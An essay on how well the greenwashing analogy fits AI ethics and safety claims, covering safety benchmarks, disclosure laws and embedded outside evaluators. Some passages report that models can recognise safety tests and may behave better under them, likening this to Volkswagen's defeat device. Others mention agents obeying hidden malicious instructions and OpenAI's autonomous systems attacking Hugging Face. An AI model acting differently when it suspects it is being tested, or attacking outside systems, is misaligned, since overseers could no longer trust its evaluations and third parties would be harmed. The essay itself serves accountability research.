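# How well the greenwashing analogy fits AI ethics and safety claims

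## What greenwashing is and how the idea was applied to AI

In 1986 the biologist Jay Westerveld wrote an essay about hotel notices that asked guests to reuse their towels to help save the planet. The hotels did not mention that this also cut their laundry bills. Westerveld called this greenwashing, and Scientific American's *Corporations Should Mean What They Say on Sustainability* traces the word to his essay.

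Greenwashing means misleading people into thinking that a company or product is better for the environment than it is. Since about 2018, critics have made a similar accusation against companies that build AI and advertise their ethics or the safety of their systems. They have coined several words for it based on "greenwashing", not all of which mean the same thing.

Scholars disagree about whether greenwashing has to be deliberate. *No End in Sight?*, a research review by Montgomery, Lyon and Barg (2023), counts any communication that misleads people into "overly positive beliefs" about an organisation's environmental record, so a hotel manager who sincerely believes in the towel notice could still be greenwashing. *After greenwashing* (Bowen, 2014) treats it as a deliberate strategy. Bowen also points out that the word has two derivations. The Oxford English Dictionary derives it from "whitewash",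 the covering-up of unpleasant facts. Early American writers associated it with "brainwash" and used it for any show of environmental concern that serves as cover for a company's other business. A company can greenwash in the American sense without saying anything false, and most of the first accusations against AI companies were of this kind.

### Why a green claim can pay

Economists sort goods by when the buyer finds out what they are like. Dulleck and colleagues' *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives petrol as an example of an ordinary good, whose characteristics everyone knows. Buyers inspect clothes before paying for them, and judge wine by drinking it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which have qualities that buyers cannot check even after buying and using the product. A driver who pays for a car repair often never learns whether the car needed it. Environmental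 claims also belong in this category, because a driver who knows what petrol does in the engine still cannot tell from it how the seller treats the coastline.

If buyers will pay extra for such a quality, or merely think better of a seller who has it, a seller benefits from claiming it, whether or not the claim is true. Making the claim usually costs much less than providing the quality. A competitor who does the real work bears that extra cost but gets no more credit than one who only makes the claim, so sellers have less reason to do the work.

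In a well-known case of greenwashing, the oil company Chevron began running its "People Do" advertisements in 1985, with pictures of a grizzly bear, a turtle and endangered birds. Bowen reports that Chevron then had a better environmental reputation than other oil companies among consumers in the areas where the campaign ran. Punishment for greenwashing seems to be rare. According to Smith School of Business' *The Many Shades of Greenwashing*, consumers do not often call greenwashers out, and share prices rarely suffer lasting damage.

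Greenwashing that improves a firm's reputation may not raise its profits, and the studies that Montgomery and colleagues reviewed had mixed results. Research on Chinese data suggests that greenwashing is profitable, but a study of firms in 58 countries found no significant effect. In the European Union, greenwashing made no financial difference to early-stage start-ups and lost money for firms eight to ten years old. Montgomery and colleagues raise the possibility that marketers greenwash to advance their own careers at shareholders' expense. If so, some firms will greenwash even when it is unprofitable, and the market will not reliably stop them.

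Bowen expected activist pranks, social media and cheap sensors to expose crude greenwashing so often that companies would soon find it too hard to keep up. In 2010, for example, the activist duo The Yes Men published a convincing parody of Chevron's "We Agree" campaign hours before it launched. Yet Montgomery and colleagues found that news articles about greenwashing rose from under 300 a year to well over 2,000 in 2021. Those counts reflect concern about greenwashing more than how common it is, but the same review also describes companies moving on to promises about the future, such as "net zero" pledges, which nobody can yet check against results.

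### From ethics washing to safetywashing

By 2018, AI companies had many ethics initiatives to advertise. The Intercept (2019) lists some from that year: Microsoft's ethical principles in January, a Facebook tool to search for bias in May, Google's "responsible practices" in June, and IBM's "AI Fairness 360" in September. Google also set up an ethics council, then cancelled it in April 2019 after a backlash over one of its members.

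Ethics washing means using ethics principles, boards or language to look responsible about AI without being bound by them. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, was among the first to object to it in print, and credited the term "ethics-washing" to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge that May. Wagner's corporate example was Google DeepMind, which had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. On a conference panel, a member of its ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for the data sharing.

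Wagner criticized the European Commission just as strongly. It planned to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and he asked why it did not simply call for those rights to be implemented. He complained that ethics had become the "soft" option for people unable or unwilling to regulate. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) similarly describes the word "ethics" being used to support deregulation and self-regulation. This already differs from the hotel towel example, because the main audience is legislators and the company is trying to avoid a binding rule.

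*Beware corporate 'machinewashing' of AI*, a Boston Globe article by Obradovich, Powers and two colleagues, made the comparison with greenwashing explicit. Citations usually date it to 2019, but it describes Google's 2018 AI principles as coming from "earlier this year", which suggests it was written in 2018. The article opens with the polluters who advertised themselves as friends of the earth around 1970, and accuses technology companies of creating a "surface illusion of positive change without the verifiable reality". Its examples are Google's seven principles, a Microsoft book on "human-centered" AI, and an ethics panel at the German software company SAP that included a theologian and a bioethicist. It proposed "truly independent oversight" as the remedy, in a passage quoted in the blogger Petervan's *From greenwashing to "machine-washing"*.

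In *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing*, Seele and Schultz (2022) adopted "machinewashing" as a technical term for misleading communication or action about the ethics of AI systems. They credit Wagner with coining the word, but his chapter uses only the older term "ethics-washing".

Other critics came to the analogy through worries about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve that Chevron owns in southern California. Chevron spends little on the preserve and, according to the post, many millions on television advertisements that feature it. The post's AI example is an unnamed company that set out to train models to use every API in the world (an API lets one program operate another). The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence",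 apparently because the work would involve collecting feedback on people's preferences.

Safetywashing is presenting a company, project or result as doing more for AI safety than it does. The post's author acknowledged having little evidence. The author had spoken to nobody at the AI company, knew its plans only from its website, and guessed that the project did harm, while allowing that the guess might be wrong. The Chevron figures came from a book hostile to corporations. The post's contribution was mainly the word, though a commenter remembered hearing "safety-washing" among AI ethics people in 2018. The post also identified a new audience. Alignment was attracting money and willing workers, so there was now something to gain by looking helpful to it.

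*Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also compares safety-washing to the "humanewashing" of meat and eggs. In one survey it cites, animal-welfare and "natural" claims on packaging made over half of consumers more inclined to buy. The post describes tactics that companies might use, without accusing any AI company by name. A company might pick whichever approach to safety is convenient. It might set up a safety team, show it to journalists and give it little power, or say "safety" when it means that its chatbot is not hateful. Vaintrob feared that, besides misleading customers, safety-washing might lead people to work for or invest in dangerous companies and the public to prepare less for the risk.

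A commenter objected to the point about hateful chatbots, arguing that a company trying to make AI harmless in the future should also make it harmless now, so work on bias is safety work. The commenter also feared that the term "safety-washing" would be used to attack anyone who favoured a different approach, especially since nobody knows which approach is correct. Vaintrob agreed that this was a danger but still distinguished between wanting to prevent sexist output for its own sake and wanting to prevent AI from killing everyone.

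That distinction is worth keeping, whichever problem one thinks more serious. Ethics claims concern fairness and rights, for example whether a hiring tool treats women and men alike. Safety claims concern accidents, misuse and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system. Evidence for one is seldom evidence for the other: a bias test on the hiring tool does not show whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon. (An AI company that overstates how small its own carbon footprint is commits ordinary greenwashing, which is a different matter.)

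Companies themselves blur the line between ethics and safety. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained any form of the word "ethics". In 2024, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times and "ethics" seven times. Of the 52 research articles OpenAI had filed under "Ethics & Safety", seven used the word "ethics" in the text. Word counts don't separate claims about child protection from claims about catastrophe, since "safe" is used for both. But a critic looking only for ethics washing would find few relevant claims on OpenAI's website.

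### Seele and Schultz's mapping

Seele and Schultz made the most systematic attempt to carry the older research across. They compare greenwashing and machinewashing along five dimensions.

The antecedents, or conditions that lead to the behaviour, are very similar in both cases. The main one is uncertain regulation, followed by pressure from campaigners, the media, competitors and investors. The goals are also very similar. Companies want reputation, an edge over rivals and public acceptance, and AI companies also want to keep control of their data and algorithms and of the debate about them. The third and fourth dimensions are practices and examples. The outcomes in both cases include a better image and attention drawn away from the core business, while preventing regulation is a more important outcome for AI.

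The practices fall into six types, of which five have a green counterpart.

| How the company misleads | Green example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Eco-friendly", "all-natural" | "Trustworthy AI", "fair AI" |
| Images and labels | Flowers blooming from exhaust pipes | The show robot Sophia |
| Omission | Presenting a forced clean-up as voluntary | Rarely mentioning the many people who label the training data |
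| AI itself | None | A software update that quietly changes what a system is used for |
| Symbolic action | Efficient light bulbs from a factory that pollutes rivers | An ethics committee that depends on management's approval and money |
| Lobbying | Advertising environmental responsibility while facing new legislation | Paying for a university institute that trains AI ethicists |

The match is close for words and symbolic action, and looser elsewhere. Some of the AI examples fit poorly under Seele and Schultz's own definition. For example, IBM's boast that its Watson system was helping doctors "outthink cancer" exaggerated what a product could do and has little to do with claims about ethics. Deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings of real people, use AI to deceive but make no claim about how responsible their makers are. Seele and Schultz also describe lobbying as something that takes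 machinewashing beyond greenwashing, yet they give an example of lobbying from greenwashing themselves. They mark the funding of academic research as the part of lobbying that is peculiar to AI.

They are more definite about how the two phenomena differ, and list seven differences. Machinewashing appeared quickly, alongside a disruptive technology, and AI has so many uses that there is far more to make claims about. These are differences of degree. A more serious difference is that AI systems change after release. A box of recycled tissues doesn't change after its label is printed, but an update to an AI model can make an accurate statement about it untrue. Automated decisions also make it harder to say who is responsible for a bad result, and the systems are opaque, often even to experts.

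Seele and Schultz add that AI harms are less tangible than environmental ones, comparing a leak of private data with an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The comparison makes environmental issues seem a little more tangible than they are. People can't see carbon dioxide or the recycled fibre in a tissue either, though they have learned to measure both.

The remaining difference, in outside scrutiny, has narrowed but not closed. Seele and Schultz wrote that greenwashing had developed under scrutiny from campaign groups and government agencies, whereas AI had almost no dedicated watchdogs apart from a few organisations such as AlgorithmWatch. Wagner found only draft guidelines and an unspecified threat of stricter rules. Since then the EU has adopted the AI Act, a binding 2024 regulation with provisions on general-purpose models, which Wilfley and colleagues drew on when choosing a company to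 study. However, a law about AI systems does not by itself make anyone check what companies say about them.

Seele and Schultz warned researchers against accepting their analogy for its own sake. They asked for more evidence on its limits and noted that work on machinewashing was still largely conceptual. Their practical worry was that regulators and campaigners can test a green claim by examining a product's components or auditing a work site, but would usually need the company's cooperation to test claims about an AI system.

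## Whether AI safety has anything like an emissions figure

The commenter on *Beware safety-washing* who feared that the word would be used to attack rivals also argued that AI companies are harder to judge than companies making green claims. Anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions or how it treats its animals, but the commenter thought it very hard to look at an AI company and say objectively that it is "doing it wrong". Vaintrob doubted that the correct approaches to the climate or to humane food are as settled as this implies.

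People who disagree about climate policy can still agree on what a tonne of carbon dioxide is, and can catch a company lying about how many it emits. The comparison with AI therefore depends on whether AI safety has anything countable that people with rival views of safety would accept as a measure.

### How a company counts its emissions

New Zealand's Ministry for the Environment publishes a guide to the arithmetic. A company multiplies the quantity of each fuel it burns by an emission factor, which is the amount of greenhouse gas that one unit of the fuel gives off:

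E = Q × F

Suppose a delivery firm burns 100,000 litres of diesel in its vans in a year and 1,400 kg of bottled gas (LPG) to heat its office. The 2026 emission factor for diesel in vehicles is 2.67 kg per litre, so the vans emit about 267 tonnes. The factor for LPG is 2.97 kg per kilogram, which adds about 4 tonnes and brings the total to about 271 tonnes.

These are tonnes of "carbon dioxide equivalent". Burning fuel also releases a little methane and nitrous oxide, which trap more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide, so the guide multiplies their weights by 28 and 265 respectively before adding them to the total.

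The result is useful for four reasons. It uses one unit, so the firm can add emissions from its vans to those from its heating, and an investor can add one firm's total to another's. It has a known link to harm, because a tonne warms the planet by about the same amount whoever emits it. A second accountant with the same fuel bills would get the same answer. Finally, the uncertainty can be estimated, and the Ministry puts it at about 1.2% for the diesel factor.

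In Katie Couric Media's *Companies Are Hyping AI the Same Way They Talked Up Sustainability*, Suvrat Dhanorkar recalls that in the early 2000s every company measured sustainability in its own way, which made comparison impossible. Common measures had to be developed, so the lack of one for AI today does not prove that one is impossible.

### Where green figures fail

Emissions figures become less reliable the further the emissions are from the company's own fuel use. The diesel factor leaves out emissions from extracting, refining and transporting the fuel. Accountants loosely call these supply-chain emissions, a category that also includes staff travel on other companies' trains, and a company usually has to estimate them from averages. Those averages can be very inaccurate. Britain's official factor for international rail rose by about 155% in one year because the old one dated from before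 the pandemic, according to *2026 Government Greenhouse Gas Conversion Factors For Company Reporting* (Bert, Bahou and Robertson, 2026). A firm whose staff took the same trains as the year before would report about two and a half times the emissions for those trips.

The figure for British electricity moved in the opposite direction, falling by 26%. About 19 points of that came from a cleaner grid, and the other six or seven from changes and corrections to the method. So an office that used the same amount of electricity in both years can report that its emissions from electricity fell by a quarter, although the real part of that reduction came from the grid and not from anything the office did.

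Companies can also offset their emissions by buying carbon credits, each of which stands for a tonne that someone else avoided emitting. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), the largest check on these credits, covered a fifth of all credits issued to date, or almost a billion tonnes. It drew on 14 studies of 2,346 projects and 51 studies of comparable projects without credits, according to the Max Planck Society's *Climate Impact of Carbon Crediting Projects Is Substantially Overestimated*. Less than 16% of the credits were real reductions, so a firm that offset 1,000 tonnes with average credits and called itself carbon neutral would have cancelled fewer than 160. The share was 68% for projects that destroy the industrial gas HFC-23, 25% for avoided deforestation and 11% for cleaner cookstoves, and the analysis found no significant reduction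 for wind power.

Stephen Lezak of Oxford's Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment, who co-wrote a review of 25 years of evidence on offsets, blamed deep-seated problems rather than "a few bad apples". One difficulty is that a credit represents the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and the latter cannot be measured directly.

ESG ratings, which are broader and score companies on their environmental, social and governance performance, do worse still. Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon (2020), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six leading raters and found an average correlation of 0.54 between them, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Credit ratings correlate at 0.99. The ESG raters differ over what to include, how to measure it and how much weight to give it. For example, one might assess labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number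 of court cases that workers bring. Berg (2025) later attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, and expects it to persist because ESG has no single measurable outcome. Credit ratings can be checked against whether the borrower defaults.

Even a good physical measurement can fail if the thing being tested can detect the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. The scandal broke in 2015 and, according to Dhanorkar, cost the company more than $30 billion.

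Vaintrob was right that green standards are less reliable than they look from outside. But they are most reliable for fuel, less so for supply chains, less still for offsets, and least for "sustainability" as a whole, so a critic of a green claim can at least say where it falls in that order.

### What an AI company could count

The obvious candidates are harmful-output rates, benchmark scores, incident counts and expert grades.

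Harmful-output rates come closest to the emissions equation. A tester sends a model many dangerous requests and counts how often it complies. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose multiplying that rate by how common such requests are in real use. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate speech. Hateful requests were almost three times as common as self-harm requests in a public collection of real chats. The multiplication gives about one bad answer per 100,000 queries for self-harm and seven for hate speech.

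The tester can't add them up, however. Methane and carbon dioxide can go into the same total because physicists know how much each warms the planet, but nobody can say how many hateful jokes equal one piece of encouragement to self-harm. Yu and colleagues ran into this problem when they built a trial measure of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental distress. They asked experts how to weight severity and settled on 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 for four levels of urgency. In scenarios about suicide attempts, the resulting figure for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol was about 14 times that for Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5, although each model fell short in 12.5% of its responses. Most of the gap came from the number of teenagers ChatGPT reaches, much as a large airline emits more than a small one with the same planes. The measure is reasonably close to an emissions figure for one narrow kind of harm,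 but it estimates exposure to poor answers rather than injuries, and its weights rest on expert opinion.

Most safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, fall well short of an emissions figure. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 separated severe harms from mild ones. About 81% tested only for known risks. Halving a model's toxicity score may not halve the harm it does, because nobody has calibrated the scale against anything outside the test, the way thermometers are calibrated against the freezing point of water.

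Benchmark results are also often reported without any measure of their precision. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks, and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The New Zealand guide, by contrast, gives a margin of error for every fuel. Among the benchmarks that defined what they measured, almost half used a definition that was open to dispute. The reviewers gave "harmlessness" as an example of a contested term.

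*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that three AI safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models very differently, much as ESG raters disagree about companies. The benchmarks are for agents, meaning models that act through software tools. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did, InjecAgent whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in what it reads, and AgentHarm whether it carries out harmful tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came top on AgentHarm but bottom at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, where it got 4% of them right. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model can appear safe because it is unable to do the task.

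A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on R-Judge's headline measure, ahead of five of the 21 models with valid results. Wang and colleagues do not think the disagreement makes any of these benchmarks invalid, since each tests a different behaviour. But because of it, a company can't present its model's score on one benchmark as a measure of the model's overall safety.

Expert grades have the same problem. A panel that grades AI companies on safety has to choose what to include, how to judge it and how to weigh it, as ESG raters do. Nobody can add two grades together, and a different panel may well give different ones.

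### Safety scores that follow capability

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities published *Safetywashing*, a paper with the same title as the LessWrong post about Chevron's butterflies. They asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is.

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted mix of those scores on which the models differed most. That mix explained 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. In the table, 100% means the rankings are in the same order, 0% means they are unrelated,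 and −100% means they are in reverse order. All the benchmarks are scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What the model should do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
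| Human Jailbreaks | Resist prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid parroting the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a company can raise its "safety" score on them simply by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting one part of BBQ, a bias benchmark, as a safety result. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and the benchmark's creators had included it only for comparison.

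The improvement in such cases can still be real, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods does less harm of that kind, whatever the reason. But as with the office that has cleaner electricity, the better number is not evidence of special effort on safety. It would also be a mistake to treat capability as safety, because in the bottom rows of the table the more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more about biological weapons.

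Those percentages describe models from the time of Llama 2 and Mixtral, and such results can depend heavily on which models a researcher picks. When Wang and colleagues expanded their sample from nine models to 20, the correlation between a general knowledge test and one of their safety scores fell from 0.85 to 0.16. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how AI agents fail, concludes that agents' capability and safety improve only partly in step, and that training aimed at safety helped more than capability alone would predict. It also reports that several of the most-cited benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent checks.

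### Models that recognise a test

AI models can often recognise a safety test, as Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests, possibly without anyone having designed them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from safety tests and others from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A model scoring 0.89 would pick out the test about nine times in ten when shown one test and one real session. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

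This shows that models can recognize a test when asked, but not whether they do so unprompted or behave better when they suspect one, which Li and colleagues leave aside. If models do behave better, their test results will overstate how well they normally behave. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, describes benchmark scores as "optimistic upper bounds" for this reason, and argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of test awareness was measured.

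Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat emissions tests, whereas an AI developer could publish inflated scores in good faith if its model had learned by itself to behave better in tests than in real use. Inspectors can also measure a car's exhaust on the road, but the nearest equivalent for a chatbot is the record of what it does for real users, which the company holds.

### Why a clean record proves little

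Counting incidents avoids the problem of artificial tests and has the most direct link to harm. But an incident is a poor unit, because one may be an embarrassing reply and another a death. The total also rises when more people use AI or more journalists report on it. For common harms, researchers could improve on this by counting serious cases per million uses, as road-safety statisticians count deaths per mile.

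Counting past incidents won't work for catastrophes, which many safety claims are about, because they are much rarer than a factory's daily emissions. If a disaster strikes at random once a year on average, there is still a 5% chance of three years passing without one, so at the usual 95% confidence, three clean years rule out only rates above one a year. Ruling out one a century would take 300 clean years, and developers replace their models within months. A company that says its systems have never caused a disaster may be telling the truth, but the reader learns very little about the risk from that.

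### Two claims of 20%

A company might claim that its emissions fell 20% and that its new model is 20% safer. Checking each claim would require the following:

| "Our emissions fell 20%" | "Our new model is 20% safer" |
|---|---|
| Fuel and electricity records for both years | Access to both the old model and the new one |
| A list of the sites, vehicles and suppliers in the total | A list of the harms that "safer" covers, and a way to weigh them against each other |
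| The emission factors for both years, and any change of method | The test questions and scoring rule, and any change to either |
| The figure without offsets | Evidence that the score reflects more than general capability |
| Any factory that closed or moved to a supplier | Data on how often people make such requests, and what follows when the model complies |
| | Evidence that the model behaves the same way outside the test |

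An accountant may need weeks to work through the left-hand column, and the supply-chain figures will be rough, but the result can be calculated. In the right-hand column, the calculation can't get past the second row because there are no agreed weights. The company has to specify what the 20% is a percentage of before anyone can debate the evidence.

It could have made a smaller claim, such as that the old model complied with 100 of 500 dangerous requests in a named test and the new one with 80. Someone else could rerun that test. Anyone who knows some statistics could also point out that, if each model faced its own random sample of requests, a drop from 100 to 80 could easily be luck.

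Like "this model is safe," the smaller claim is an outcome claim, meaning a claim about a result. It can be checked because it specifies the test and the number. So can a claim about a medical system's error rate on a stated set of scans, or about the gap between men and women in a hiring tool's recommendations on a stated set of applications. Such claims tell the public less than "safe" would if that word had a definite meaning, but an outsider can show when they are false.

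Process claims, which concern what a company does, are often easier to check. "We test every model before release" is false if one model went out untested. The dates of the tests and releases show whether that happened, so checking the claim doesn't require agreement on the right approach to safety. However, a company can satisfy a process claim with a trivial test. The claim is more useful if the company specifies the test and which result would stop the release. ESG raters also choose between measuring processes and outcomes. Berg and colleagues note that some indicators record whether a firm has a code of conduct, while others record how often things go wrong.

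### When the accusation does the damage

People now use "safety washing" so broadly that there is some support for the fear that the term will be used to attack rivals. A recent paper, *Safety Washing*, uses it to mean the systematic overestimation of model safety by current tests. By that definition, a developer could be involved in safety washing just by running the usual benchmarks and reporting the results honestly. The problem is real, but the name sounds like an accusation of bad faith.

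Bietti described companies using the word "ethics" to ward off regulation, but she was equally worried about the reaction to them, which she called "ethics bashing." Critics see a powerless ethics board, conclude that ethics is public relations, and reject moral philosophy along with the board. People who do serious ethics work inside companies then lose their standing with both sides.

In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt has no patience with ethics washing, but he thinks critics whitewash people, themselves included, when they set "big bad AI" against "good little us". He remembers a notice taped to the back of a railway station cash register that told staff to smile when they gave change. He suggests we should not be surprised that people who were already ordering workers to smile now build chatbots that commiserate.

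Most of this doesn't apply to an accusation about a specific claim. When Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind, they named the benchmark and gave the correlation that made it a poor measure of safety. Google DeepMind could answer with its own evidence, and neither side first had to settle the right approach to AI safety or give up on ethics. Harcourt's complaint is harder to avoid, because a critic who is right about a benchmark can still be smug.

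This rule also covers companies that mislead by emphasis without saying anything false, as Chevron did with its butterflies. Critics made a specific complaint about Chevron, comparing what it spent on the preserve with what it spent on advertising the preserve, and someone can look up both amounts.

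## Disclosure rules and third-party verification

Companies with high greenhouse gas emissions would rather not publish them, so many governments require large companies to do so. These rules don't require companies to emit less, but their supporters expect investors and campaigners to compare companies and put pressure on the worst, and managers to look for ways to cut emissions when they see a competitor doing better.

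Since 2013, Britain has required listed companies to state in their annual reports the year's emissions in tonnes, the previous year's figure, and at least one ratio, such as tonnes per million pounds of sales, which lets readers compare a large company with a small one. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared companies under this rule with listed companies elsewhere in Europe, before and after the rule began. The emissions data came from the registry of the EU's carbon market, where both groups already had to report, so a company couldn't appear to improve by changing how it wrote its annual report.

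The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others, with no noticeable drop in their profit margins. This comparison can't rule out the effects of other British policies in those years. But the registry had been public all along, which suggests that adding up the emissions from a company's plants and showing shareholders the total made a difference. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that industrial sites in the United States cut emissions by 7.9% after a federal programme began publishing their emissions data, partly because managers could now compare their site with similar ones.

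### What AI developers have to publish

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, also relies on publication. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and imposes its strictest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

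The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model from theft, and how it handles risks from using the model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and give reasons for any important change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report in which it summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and states how far outside evaluators took part, although the law does not require it to use any.

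The framework describes a procedure, and the transparency report gives the developer's judgement after following it. Neither has to include a standard measure comparable to a tonne of emissions, since safety has no common unit. One developer might report that its model gives amateurs little help in making a dangerous virus, and another that its model adds little to what an expert could find in a library. Even if both statements are true, a reader can't tell from them which model is safer.

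That removes most of what made emissions reporting work. Investors can't rank the two developers, campaigners can't show that either has got worse since last year, and managers can't see that they are behind. Readers can still hold a developer to its own framework, which is a gain over the ethics principles of 2018, which seldom defined what would count as breaking them. But the developer may redact its documents to protect trade secrets or security. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

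The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter send a framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. The code is stronger than SB 53 on outside checks. It normally calls for independent evaluators to test the model, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

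### Who picks and pays the auditor

Publishing a figure does little good if the figure is false. The usual remedy is third-party verification, a check by a body the company does not control. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how easily this can fail. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing the client.

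Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They left 240 of 473 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233 over two years. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Other technical staff repeated the readings at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate. Independent teams took readings in both groups to find out how much the plants really polluted.

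Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from the new system attracting more honest people.

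The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator could shut them down. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Gujarat's regulator found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment in 2015.

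The Gujarat auditors were qualified and had the right equipment, but under the old system most violations still went unreported. An AI company that hires a respected evaluator may therefore be giving the public less assurance than it seems.

### The evaluators who moved in

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. In that incident, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterward, in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outsiders access similar to an employee's.

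On 15 October, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced models. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team of six gets company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

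In November OpenAI followed with a pilot for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential material and to delay publication. Each will study a different subject. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

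Disclosure rules vary by organisation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They may publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way, though they can report a refusal to confirm. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that six weeks on the pilot's terms is not "employee-like" access. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

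Here is how two of these arrangements compare with Gujarat's.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the checker? | The plant | A random draw | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | Not Anthropic, apart from free use of its models | Not OpenAI, apart from computing, equipment and desks |
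| Who repeats the check? | Nobody, as a rule | Independent technical staff | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who else gets the full findings? | The regulator | The regulator | Nobody outside Anthropic | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

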